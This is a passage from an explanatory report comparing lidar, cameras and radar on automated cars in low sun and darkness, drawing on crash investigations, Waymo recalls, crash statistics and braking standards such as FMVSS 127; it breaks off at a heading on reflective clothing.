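Sunlight affects lidar because it contains the same wavelengths as the laser, and some of it enters the receiver as noise. The returning signal weakens with the square of the distance, R, and the noise grows with the square root of the sunlight received, B. If ρ is the share of the laser light that the object reflects, the maximum range follows

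R ∝ √ρ / B^(1/4)

Sixteen times as much sunlight halves a lidar's range, while an object that reflects a sixteenth as much laser light can be detected only a quarter as far away. Black paint can therefore reduce the range more than bright sun does. Reflectors and number plates make a car much easier to detect from behind, but a person in dark clothes has neither.

Waymo has stated a range of about 300 metres for the main lidar on its fifth-generation cars. Aurora, which began running driverless lorries in Texas in 2025, gives more than 450 metres for its long-range lidar. At 65 mph, 300 metres is ten seconds of travel and four times a car's stopping distance. But if Waymo's figure describes a bright target, the formula gives a range of only 75 metres for one sixteen times darker, which leaves no margin beyond the stopping distance.

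A very strong light can also leave a hole in the lidar data, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a large black area around the light source in extreme conditions. At Rimrock the sun was two degrees above the horizon, possibly almost in line with the stopped 4Runner, so lidar might have lost some points too. The survey's ratings, which run from 0 (negligible effect) to 5 (severe), suggest that lidar would still have had a much better chance than a camera of detecting the vehicle.

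| Sensor | Strong light | Fog | Heavy rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2–3 |
| Thermal camera | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Lidar | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Radar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The table also partly supports Musk, who has said that lidar works badly in snow, rain and dust because the particles scatter the laser light. Zhang and colleagues rate snow as a worse problem for lidar than for cameras.

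### Waymo on and off the freeway

Musk also said that sensor contention was why "Waymos can't drive on highways". Waymo was already testing driverless cars on freeways with its own employees. *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025) reports that the company opened freeway rides to some customers in November 2025, in cars with five lidars, six radars and 29 cameras.

Waymo withdrew from freeways after its cars drove into construction zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into such zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. It said the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

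The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. It filed a new recall but was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

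Extra sensors would probably not have helped, because the software misinterpreted the cones. A row of cones is well within the range of both lidar and cameras, and the cars that drove between the cones had presumably detected them.

Waymo's cars have also hit stationary objects, and in May 2025 the company recalled 1,212 of them over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles* reports that NHTSA had cited 16 such collisions. The recall report, quoted in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update*, attributes them to either how the system detected the object or how it responded. Chains are hard for lidar to detect because they are so thin that few laser pulses hit them. A recall a year later concerned how the cars responded to flooding they had already detected. On faster roads, a Waymo car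 that detected a flooded lane "may slow but not stop", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

None of these recalls concerns sun glare. That is the expected result if lidar and radar compensate when the sun dazzles a camera, but Waymo had carried the public on freeways for only about a year, too short a time to show much about rare events.

### Tempe, Arizona, March 2018

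The clearest case of software failing to use good detection is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018. Uber was testing an automated driving system in a modified Volvo XC90 with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The car was travelling at 39 mph, well below highway speed, when it hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

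*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) contains the car's data for the whole approach. The distances in this table are calculated from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Classification and predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | Vehicle (from radar), not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 102 m | Unknown object (from lidar), stationary |
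| 4.2 | 82 m | Vehicle, stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 m | Switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle, stationary |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Unknown object, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle, fully in the car's path |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it had no past movement from which to predict a path. It treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which it judged to be standing still or travelling along the next lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk.

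With 2.6 seconds left, the car was 50 metres away and needed about 38 metres to stop, including half a second to respond, so a correct prediction even then would have let it stop in time.

The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. It wouldn't, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Braking at the system's limit as soon as it detected the danger would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 mph.

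The supervising employee had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

The data from the Tempe crash also support using lidar, although people often cite the crash as proof that lidar doesn't help. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, while radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2. At two seconds the car was 38 metres away, so a camera-only system would have had to recognise her at once and brake without error. Radar and lidar provided more than three extra seconds, but the software failed to use them.

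The Uber crash also involved some real sensor contention. Radar had estimated the woman's speed, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no known speed. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. In a Volvo simulation that assumed the sensors worked perfectly, this braking system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations, and the car hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber was able to address these engineering faults after the crash. It changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the classification changes, and it made Volvo's braking available alongside its own system.

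### Comparing detectors, and other ways to see

Public experiments don't isolate the value of a second sensor very well. A good test would run the same fused detector on real drives into low sun, with and without its lidar. The closest evidence from the earlier benchmarks is about darkness. In the nuScenes results from Dong, Kang and colleagues, the lidar detector CenterPoint scored 35 per cent higher than the camera detector BEVFormer by day and 46 per cent higher at night, so lidar's relative advantage grew only a little in the dark. Zhang and colleagues cite a simulation in which a camera system's miss rate rose by up to 40 per cent at night or in fog. Neither result covers a stopped car at highway range with the sun behind it.

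Carmakers can also improve the camera itself. Zhang and colleagues expect high-dynamic-range cameras to work much better at tunnel exits and in direct sunlight. These cameras saturate less, but they can't remove light that the windscreen scatters.

Thermal cameras form an image from heat, so even without headlights they can make a person stand out on a cool, dark road. They work less well in strong sun, which heats the road and everything on it. Ordinary glass blocks the long infrared wavelengths they use, so they don't work behind the windscreen.

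Imaging radar may be the most promising option for stopped vehicles because it measures height. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the size of its antenna. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres. An antenna 2 centimetres tall resolves about 11 degrees, or 19 metres at a distance of 100 metres, so a stopped car and a sign above it merge into one echo. An antenna 10 centimetres tall resolves about 4 metres at that distance, just about enough to separate them. Imaging radars get the effect of a larger antenna by combining many small transmitters and receivers. Musk said in 2021 that this kind of radar would improve on cameras alone, and Electrek reports that Waymo now uses it.

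### The best case for each side

The best argument for cameras alone is that missing sensors explain few of the documented failures. In many of the Autopilot crashes, the hazard was visible in the car's own video for five seconds or more. At Tempe and in Waymo's construction zones, cars with every kind of sensor still did the wrong thing. If the main problem is recognition and judgement, a company may do better to put cheap cameras in millions of cars and learn from the rare events they record. In July 2026 Tesla cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a major accident as support for this approach, according to Sina Finance's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript* (2026). That is too few miles to prove much, because the true rate of major accidents could be as high as one in about 127,000 miles, at 95 per cent confidence.

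Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made the opposing case in a talk reported in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). He accepts that people drive with eyes alone and that cameras are a "very reasonable" choice for a system that assists a driver. But a car with no driver has to do much better than a person, and he argues that with weak sensors, safety stops improving too early. He showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera recorded almost nothing while lidar clearly detected a pedestrian at the roadside.

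Waymo also has far more mileage. Electrek cites a company report that Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles than human drivers would have had. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors, because Waymo chooses where its cars operate and can give them remote assistance.

Dolgov may concede too much about driver assistance. The human supervisor is supposed to catch what the camera misses, but low sun dazzles both at once, as it probably did at Rimrock. A backup is most useful when it doesn't fail at the same time as the system it backs up. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told the writer Walter Isaacson in an interview that where a camera is blinded, lidar "will see exactly what's in front of you" (Fortune, 2025). The Ford BlueCruise cars in the two fatal crashes had radar but no lidar.

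## Crash statistics for low sun, dawn, dusk and darkness

If low sun impairs an automated car's cameras, the car should crash more often when driving toward the sun. Human drivers also crash more in some kinds of light than in others, so a fair comparison needs crash rates per mile for both automated cars and human drivers, in low sun and in ordinary light. Nobody appears to have published all four rates, so researchers have used hospital records, police files and manufacturers' crash reports.

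### Human drivers in bright sun and in the dark

*Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight* (Redelmeier and Raza, 2017) covers 11,539 patients admitted to Canada's largest trauma hospital after road crashes between 1995 and 2014. For each crash, the researchers compared the weather with conditions at the same place and hour a week earlier and a week later. This design rules out differences between roads and keeps the traffic similar.

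The sun was shining at 2,487 of the crashes, compared with an average of 2,259 on the control days. Redelmeier and Raza calculated that bright sun raised the risk of a life-threatening crash by 16 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9 to 24 per cent. A clear sky at night did not significantly change the risk.

The study measured sunny weather, though, not glare. "Bright sunlight" meant daylight with clouds over less than half of the sky, regardless of the sun's position, and the records didn't give the direction of travel. The extra risk was greatest in the early afternoon, when the sun is usually too high to shine straight into a driver's eyes. Redelmeier and Raza suspect that drivers speed up because bright light creates an illusion that distant scenery is closer and the car is moving more slowly. They list glare as another possible cause.

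To isolate glare, a study could use the sun's position and the car's heading. On an east–west highway on a clear evening, westbound drivers face the sun and eastbound drivers have it behind them. If W and E are the numbers of westbound and eastbound crashes in that hour, the effect of the sun is roughly

(W / E on clear evenings) / (W / E on overcast evenings)

The overcast evenings correct for commuter traffic being heavier in one direction. The method needs no mileage figures as long as clouds don't change the share of traffic going each way. It would work equally well for automated cars, but it needs the exact time and heading of every crash.

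*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites a British analysis by Raynham and colleagues that found 19.3 per cent more crashes after dark than in the daytime. Alcohol and drowsiness contribute to crashes at night, as well as poor visibility. An automated system is affected by neither alcohol nor drowsiness, so it could crash less often in the dark than the average human driver without seeing any better.

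### An odds ratio of 5.25

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) draws on 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles and about 35,000 of human-driven ones. Its main analysis uses only 548 crashes from California, all involving cars with Level 4 systems, some with a person at the wheel. It does not include cars with partial driving automation, such as Teslas on Autopilot.

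Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of the 548 automated-vehicle crashes with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same location, or at a similar one within five miles if there weren't enough. They also matched the type of road, the day of the week and the time of day. They then used a statistical model to estimate which features were more common in the automated-vehicle crashes than in their matches. The odds ratio for dawn or dusk was 5.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.55 to 10.79.

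The odds here are the number of crashes at dawn or dusk divided by the number at other times. The odds ratio divides the odds for automated cars by the odds for human drivers. In its simplest form, without the model's adjustments, it combines crash rates with mileage:

odds ratio = (R at dawn or dusk / R at other times) × (M at dawn or dusk / M at other times)

R is the automated crash rate per mile divided by the human rate, and M is automated miles divided by human miles. If both groups drive the same share of their miles at dawn and dusk, and automated cars crash at 0.3 times the human rate the rest of the time, an odds ratio of 5.25 implies that their rate at dawn and dusk would be about 1.6 times the human rate. Across the confidence interval, that figure ranges from about 0.8 to 3.2. The odds ratio therefore doesn't mean that automated cars are 5.25 times as likely as people to crash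 at dusk, although the study's abstract can easily give that impression.

### Fourteen crashes

The estimate rests on only 14 automated crashes at dawn or dusk, which are 2.55 per cent of the 548 automated crashes in Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement. The share among human crashes was 4.89 per cent, so the simple comparison gives the opposite result. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), another study of California crashes, also reports a low share at dusk or dawn, 3 per cent.

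The table compares the simple odds ratios, calculated from the shares in the supplement, with those from the model.

| Feature of the crash | Automated | Human | Simple odds ratio | Odds ratio in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 2.55% | 4.89% | 0.51 | 5.25 |
| Rain | 2.92% | 5.19% | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Turning | 10.77% | 10.49% | 1.03 | 1.99 |
| Entering a traffic lane | 9.03% | 3.03% | 3.18 | 0.27 |
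| Running off the road | 1.82% | 1.71% | 1.07 | 0.02 |

The columns need not agree, because the human shares cover all of the roughly 35,000 crashes and the model uses only 2,740 matched ones. But the differences are very large, and the one for dawn or dusk is hard to explain. If the matching alone produced the 5.25, only about 14 of the 2,740 human crashes could have happened at dawn or dusk. Their share would then be a tenth of that among all the human crashes, even though Abdel-Aty and Ding chose human crashes from the same time of day as the automated ones.

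The rest of the difference would have to come from the model's adjustments for ten other features. Those features include how the cars collided and how badly people were hurt, which are partly results of the crash. With only 14 crashes at dawn or dusk, such adjustments can change the estimate a lot.

Matching crashes by time of day also removes much of the variation in light whose effect the study was trying to measure. At 6 p.m. on a given road, the light differs mainly by season. If test cars drove more miles in some months than in others, that alone could shift the odds ratio.

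Even a reliable odds ratio wouldn't show that the cars' sensors had failed. In the full set of rear-end crashes between Level 4 cars and ordinary ones, the ordinary car hit the Level 4 car in 252 cases, and the Level 4 car hit the ordinary car in 67. A person was driving the Level 4 car in 72 per cent of those 67. Some of the 14 crashes may therefore have involved a dazzled human driver running into an automated car that had stopped correctly.

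Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras may adapt too slowly to changing light and that shadows and reflections may cause errors. This is plausible, but the crash data don't test it. Hope's *Self-Driving Cars Safer Than Humans Except in Turns, Study Finds* reports two common criticisms: the sample is small, and companies may not report their own crashes accurately. Luis Ignacio Hojas, a lecturer at the Polytechnic University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that the statistical approach obscures the specific technical problems behind the crashes.

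The "dawn or dusk" category is also a poor measure of low sun. Police may well use it for the twilight after sunset, when the sun can't cause glare. The Rimrock crash happened shortly before sunset and could easily appear in a database as a daylight crash.

### Driverless cars after dark

Later data from driverless fleets are more informative about darkness but include almost nothing on low sun. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. All three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers.

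Of the 64 crashes, 26 (41 per cent) happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that these shares don't show relative risk, because nobody has published how many miles either group drove in the dark.

The figures do allow a rough check, however. The table divides each number of crashes by all the miles driven, in any light.

| Light | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million total miles | Human drivers, per million total miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate |
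|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 26 | 0.52 | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| Light, including dawn and dusk | 38 | 0.76 | 2.89 | 0.26 |

If Waymo drove the same share of its miles in the dark as people did, its crash rate in the dark was about half of theirs. The rates would be equal only if Waymo's share were less than half the human share, which is unlikely for a taxi service that runs at night. So Waymo's cars probably crash less often per mile than people do in the dark, at least on city streets.

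The table suggests that Waymo's vehicles lose some of their advantage at night, but this is less clear. The apparent loss would disappear if people drove 25 per cent of their miles in the dark and Waymo drove 38 per cent.

The most relevant crashes here are those in which the automated car runs into the back of another vehicle. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars did this only twice, a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern across all the companies that file driverless crash reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit another vehicle. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit. Jang's study also casts some doubt on Abdel-Aty and Ding's other main finding, that automated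 cars do worse when turning. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, though Jang cautions that the two studies aren't directly comparable.

This evidence doesn't settle the argument about highway driving with cameras, because Waymo's cars use other sensors besides cameras and had no driverless mileage on freeways during the study. Teoh and colleagues also counted dawn and dusk as "light", so their figures can't confirm or refute the odds ratio of 5.25.

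Separate figures for low sun wouldn't have helped much either. If 1 per cent of the 50 million miles were driven into low sun, Waymo's average crash rate would imply 0.64 crashes on those miles. To expect ten, the company would need to drive about 780 million miles in total.

### Emergency braking for pedestrians

Automatic emergency braking is in far more cars, so its effect in different light is easier to measure. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Jessica Cicchino, IIHS, 2022) compared cars with and without automatic braking that detects pedestrians, on models where it was optional. It covered nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, cars with the system had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 30 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes with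 injuries.

Cicchino used two measures of how much the cars were on the road. One was the number of years they were insured, which can't be divided into day and night. The other was the number of crashes of a kind the system can't affect. This second method, called quasi-induced exposure, partly makes up for the lack of mileage data for each light condition.

In an invented example of crashes in the dark, cars with the system hit 80 pedestrians and are rear-ended 1,000 times, while cars without it hit 100 pedestrians and are rear-ended 1,250 times. Both groups hit 8 pedestrians for every 100 times they are rear-ended, so the system makes no difference, even though the cars with it hit fewer people.

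The real results by light and speed limit come from a subset of nearly 650 crashes with more detailed information, as Automotive Fleet reports.

| Condition | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | 33% lower |
| Night, unlit road | Virtually no effect |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit above 50 mph | No reduction |

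The figures for artificial light and low speed limits come from *Automatic Emergency Braking With Pedestrian Detection Tested*, and the one for fast roads comes from Streetsblog (2022). IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) reports that more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, where pedestrian AEB had almost no effect.

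This is the clearest real-world evidence that darkness reduces the benefit of automatic braking. The almost equal results for daylight and lit roads suggest that street lamps give these systems enough light. But fast roads are often unlit, which makes the effects of darkness and speed difficult to separate in a sample of 650 crashes. Some systems, including the Mach-E's according to Ford's manual, are also designed not to respond to pedestrians at high speed in any light. The "dawn, dusk or night" group combines twilight with full darkness, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of glare.

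The cars in the study are now at least six years old. Newer systems may do better in the dark, and track tests can reveal any improvement much sooner than crash records can.

### What carmakers have to report

The main national source of crash data on partial driving automation (Level 2) is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. According to the NTSB, a Level 2 crash must be reported if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Tesla's internal records have missed some crashes with FSD engaged, and Ford's reports have a more basic gap.

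Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025. It learned of 16 from the driver or the driver's representative, one from an NTSB inquiry and one from a search of social media. Only two reports list the car's data connection as the source, and in one of those the driver had told Ford. The source of 11 is unknown. Ford's data connection doesn't transmit signs of a crash such as an airbag deployment, so Ford may never hear about a crash if nobody contacts the company.

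Tesla's cars automatically report airbag deployments, so Tesla will learn of many crashes that Ford would miss. The number of reports therefore can't show which company's system is safer. The NTSB found that manufacturers differed in how many crashes they reported and how they learned of them, and concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete.

Automatic reporting has gaps too. In a letter to NHTSA published by Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out that Tesla may receive no data if a crash destroys the car's communication equipment. They also object that Tesla's published safety statistics count a crash against FSD only if FSD was on within five seconds of the crash, rather than NHTSA's 30. If a driver alarmed by glare turned FSD off six seconds before impact, the crash would appear in NHTSA's data but not in Tesla's statistics.

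Driverless crash reports are hard to compare with police data. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact, however slight, while people don't report about half of all crashes to the police. Several companies could also report the same crash. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records covering 977 incidents, and judged 159 of those incidents serious enough to compare with police data.

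Companies also fill in the same form differently. For a car with nobody in the driver's seat, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only "none" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

Glare is particularly likely to go unrecorded in these data. The federal crash categories that Jang used divide light into daylight, dawn or dusk, dark with street lighting and dark without it, so a crash counts as "daylight" whether the car was facing a blinding sun or had the sun behind it. Glare will usually appear only if the company mentions it in the written description, and companies leave much more obvious facts out of these descriptions. Of 112 driverless crashes in which an airbag deployed, at least 20 had descriptions that didn't mention the airbag. Tesla withholds most of its descriptions.

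### The 2026 changes

NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for minor driverless crashes in June 2025, which should make future comparisons with police data easier. In 2026 it sought approval to collect the reports for three more years, with modifications. In its first notice, NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection. By May, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, it was asking to reinstate a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed.

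According to the senators, companies still did not have to report their mileage or the number of vehicles they operated. NHTSA has described the order as an early warning of possible defects, not a way to compare companies' safety. That purpose is reasonable, because one well-documented crash can reveal a defect without any mileage data. But the order does not provide the figures needed to check, for any lighting condition, a company's claim that its system is safer than a human driver.

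In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports by location, keep one up-to-date record for each crash and stop companies from redacting entire descriptions. The senators also asked for mileage, along with road type and operating conditions.

Monthly mileage would give an overall crash rate but not one for low sun. A low-sun rate would also require companies to report how many miles their cars drove with the sun low and ahead, which they could calculate from the cars' data.

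## Track tests and safety standards

It may take many years of crash records to show how well automated cars perform in low sun. On a test track, engineers can drive a car toward a dummy car parked in its lane and get a result the same afternoon. But the result applies only to the speeds, targets and light they chose, and for years those speeds were far below highway speed.

Ford's Mach-E did well in the official braking tests of its time, but the NTSB found that none of those tests came close to the speeds in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes. The table also includes the UN rule for automatic emergency braking and the new US standard, FMVSS 127.

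| Test or crash | Fastest approach to a stopped vehicle |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 152, collision fully avoided | 25 mph |
| US government ratings for the 2022 Mach-E | 25 mph for braking, 45 mph for warnings |
| IIHS ratings before April 2025 | 25 mph |
| IIHS ratings since April 2025 | 43 mph |
| Euro NCAP | 50 mph |
| FMVSS 127, driver does nothing | 50 mph |
| FMVSS 127, driver also brakes | 62 mph |
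| Philadelphia crash | 72 mph |
| San Antonio crash | 75 mph |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Including half a second to respond, a car needs about 46 metres to stop from 50 mph and about 97 metres, more than twice as far, from 75 mph.

### What FMVSS 127 requires

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 in May 2024. Under the current schedule, it will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. NHTSA estimated in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year.

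*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the eCFR, contains a general duty and a set of tests. The general duty requires a car travelling at between 6 and 90 mph to brake automatically when it is about to hit a vehicle ahead in its lane, but sets no minimum for how much the car must slow down. The tests are stricter because the car must not touch the target.

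In the stopped-vehicle test, the car drives straight at the back of a dummy car, which is in plain view for at least the last five seconds. In one set of runs, at up to 50 mph, nobody touches the brake. In another, at 43 to 62 mph, a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the collision warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (about 4 metres per second every second). NHTSA says this represents drivers who react to the warning but brake too gently, and drivers who brake so late that pressing the pedal might interrupt the automatic braking.

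From 62 mph, the robot's braking alone would take about 98 metres to stop the car, plus 28 metres travelled during the one-second delay. Unless the warning comes about 4.5 seconds before impact, the car has to supply the rest of the braking. The test is demanding, but it assumes the driver responds. The no-contact tests for a driver who does nothing, like both Ford drivers, only go up to 50 mph.

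The limits for pedestrians are lower. The car must avoid a dummy crossing the road at up to 37 mph, one standing in its path at up to 34 mph, and one walking along the lane at up to 40 mph. The general requirement to brake for pedestrians applies only up to 45 mph, so the standard does not require a car at highway speed to brake for someone standing beside a broken-down vehicle.

Stopped vehicles are also much easier to detect on a track than on a road. Testers are not allowed to run the stopped-vehicle test in rain or fog, with dirt on the sensors, beneath a bridge or sign, or with other objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path. These rules make the results repeatable, but they also remove most of the stationary radar echoes that make designers reluctant to have the system brake for stopped cars.

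### Low sun is excluded

The standard forbids testers to drive towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's direction. At 40 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Philadelphia, the sun is that low for about 80 minutes after sunrise and again before sunset in March, and for about 100 minutes each time in December. At Rimrock, the sun was about two degrees above the horizon and apparently almost straight ahead.

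The exclusion may also limit the general duty to brake, which applies under the same listed conditions as the tests. A car that never braked for anything when driving into a sunset could therefore apparently still comply. NHTSA could seek a recall of such a car, but it would have to show separately that the car was defective.

Testers have good reason to avoid low sun on a track because its glare can change quickly. The sun can move three or four degrees in 20 minutes, and by Holladay's formula, stray light in the eye falls by more than half as the sun's angle from the line of sight grows from five degrees to eight. Two cars tested 20 minutes apart would therefore face quite different glare. A lamp that travelled with the car could solve this. To deliver the 5,000 lux assumed earlier for the sun at Rimrock, a lamp two metres in front of the camera would need an intensity of 20,000 candelas,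 which is within reach of a car's main beam. Testers would still have to make the lamp look as small and sharp to the camera as the sun does.

The standard leaves another gap between "daylight" (at least 2,000 lux on the track) and "dark" (no more than 0.2 lux, about the light of a full moon). Much of dusk falls in that gap, and so does a road with street lamps, which might have 10 or 20 lux. Only the pedestrian tests include darkness. All the tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight, although by NHTSA's figures only 51 per cent of fatal rear-end crashes happen in daylight.

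### Does the standard cover the Ford crashes?

The NTSB concluded that the circumstances of both Ford crashes were probably beyond the cars' abilities but "are addressed in the performance parameters" of FMVSS 127. The standard addresses them only weakly, because both cars were travelling above 62 mph, where it requires some braking but no particular reduction in speed. A car that began to brake a tenth of a second before impact would arguably comply. The NTSB calls the benefit at such speeds speculative.

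The NTSB also writes that the requirement to avoid a collision applies at night with low-beam headlights, but the regulation specifies daylight for tests with stopped vehicles. So the NTSB's claim that a compliant Mach-E would have had to avoid the Elantra at the posted 45 mph is doubtful too. A compliant car might well have stopped, since a system that works at 50 mph in daylight has some margin at 45 mph, but the standard has no test for this in the dark.

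The NTSB calculated that braking could cut the impact speed from 74 to 39 mph, but it assumed a car that can stop by itself from 62 mph. The standard requires cars to do this only from 50 mph. A car designed to just pass that test could start braking about 30 metres away, and from 74 mph it would still hit the stopped vehicle at roughly 56 mph.

The other crashes described earlier fall outside the no-contact tests for several different reasons.

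| Crash | Speed | Why the tests would not reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | 74 mph | Side of a crossing trailer; too fast |
| Culver City, 2018 | 21 to 31 mph | Fire engine parked at an angle; cut-out |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | 69 mph | Side of a crossing trailer; before sunrise; too fast |
| Rimrock, 2023 | 65 mph | Low sun; too fast |
| San Antonio, 2024 | 75 mph | Night; too fast |
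| Philadelphia, 2024 | 72 mph | Night; possible cut-out; too fast |

The Culver City crash is the most informative entry because the car's speed was well within the standard's range. The test target is always the back of a car facing the same way as the test vehicle, so a system could pass every run and still fail to recognise a fire engine parked diagonally.

Better sensors and software should still help beyond the standard's test conditions, because manufacturers can't easily build a system that detects stopped cars well at 50 mph but not at all at 55. The standard also stops manufacturers from offering most drivers a way to switch emergency braking off. It allows testing with cruise control on, and NHTSA expects the braking to be equally good with cruise control on or off, which matters for partial automation.

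### Cut-outs in Europe, and the UN rules

Some of Euro NCAP's driver assistance tests come closer to the cut-outs at Culver City and perhaps Philadelphia. They reveal a vehicle two or three seconds before the test car, traveling at up to 56 mph, would hit it. The revealed vehicle is moving in the 2024 version, according to the NTSB. Euro NCAP's first tests of highway assistance, in 2018, used a stationary one.

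At 56 mph a car covers 25 metres a second and needs about 57 metres to stop. It can stop in time if a stopped vehicle appears three seconds (75 metres) ahead, but if the vehicle appears two seconds (50 metres) ahead, the car hits it at about 22 mph even if it responds perfectly. If the vehicle is moving, radar can detect it more easily and the car only has to slow to its speed.

Euro NCAP tests pedestrian braking both by day and at night, but it has not varied glare in the same way. Its 2023 procedure for tests with other cars instructed testers not to drive towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight. UN Regulation No. 152, which many countries use to approve emergency braking systems, has a similar instruction about low sun.

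A separate UN rule, Regulation No. 171, has covered partial driving automation since September 2024. Manufacturers must describe the limits of their systems, and the systems must try to recognise when they are reaching those limits and inform the driver. A manufacturer that lists glare from low sun as a limit therefore has to deal with it during approval, even without a glare test. How well this works depends on how closely the approval authority examines the manufacturer's evidence.

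### China's highway tests

The most realistic public tests took place in China in July 2025. The car website Dongchedi and the state broadcaster CCTV closed a stretch of expressway and tested 36 models with driver assistance switched on. The six highway scenarios included a lead car changing lanes to reveal a stopped vehicle, roadworks, a hazard at night and a dummy wild boar crossing the road. No model passed all six. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best, passing five each.

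Those results count somewhat in favour of Tesla's cameras, since many of the Chinese cars had lidar. They also fit the argument that software often matters more than sensors. But none of the six scenarios was designed to test driving in low sun, where a second kind of sensor should help most.

Huawei's car alliance declined to comment on what it called the "so-called" test. Other critics objected that conditions differed between cars and that a single run proves little. The second objection is strong. A car with an 80 per cent chance of passing each scenario would pass at least five of six about 66 per cent of the time, and one with a 60 per cent chance would do so about 23 per cent of the time. The ranking of individual models is therefore unreliable, but the finding that many cars fail in such scenarios is much less likely to be due to luck.

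In September 2025 China's industry ministry published a draft compulsory national standard for partial driving automation, with requirements for track tests, road tests and driver monitoring. The ministry proposed applying it from 2027.

### A dummy in reflective clothing

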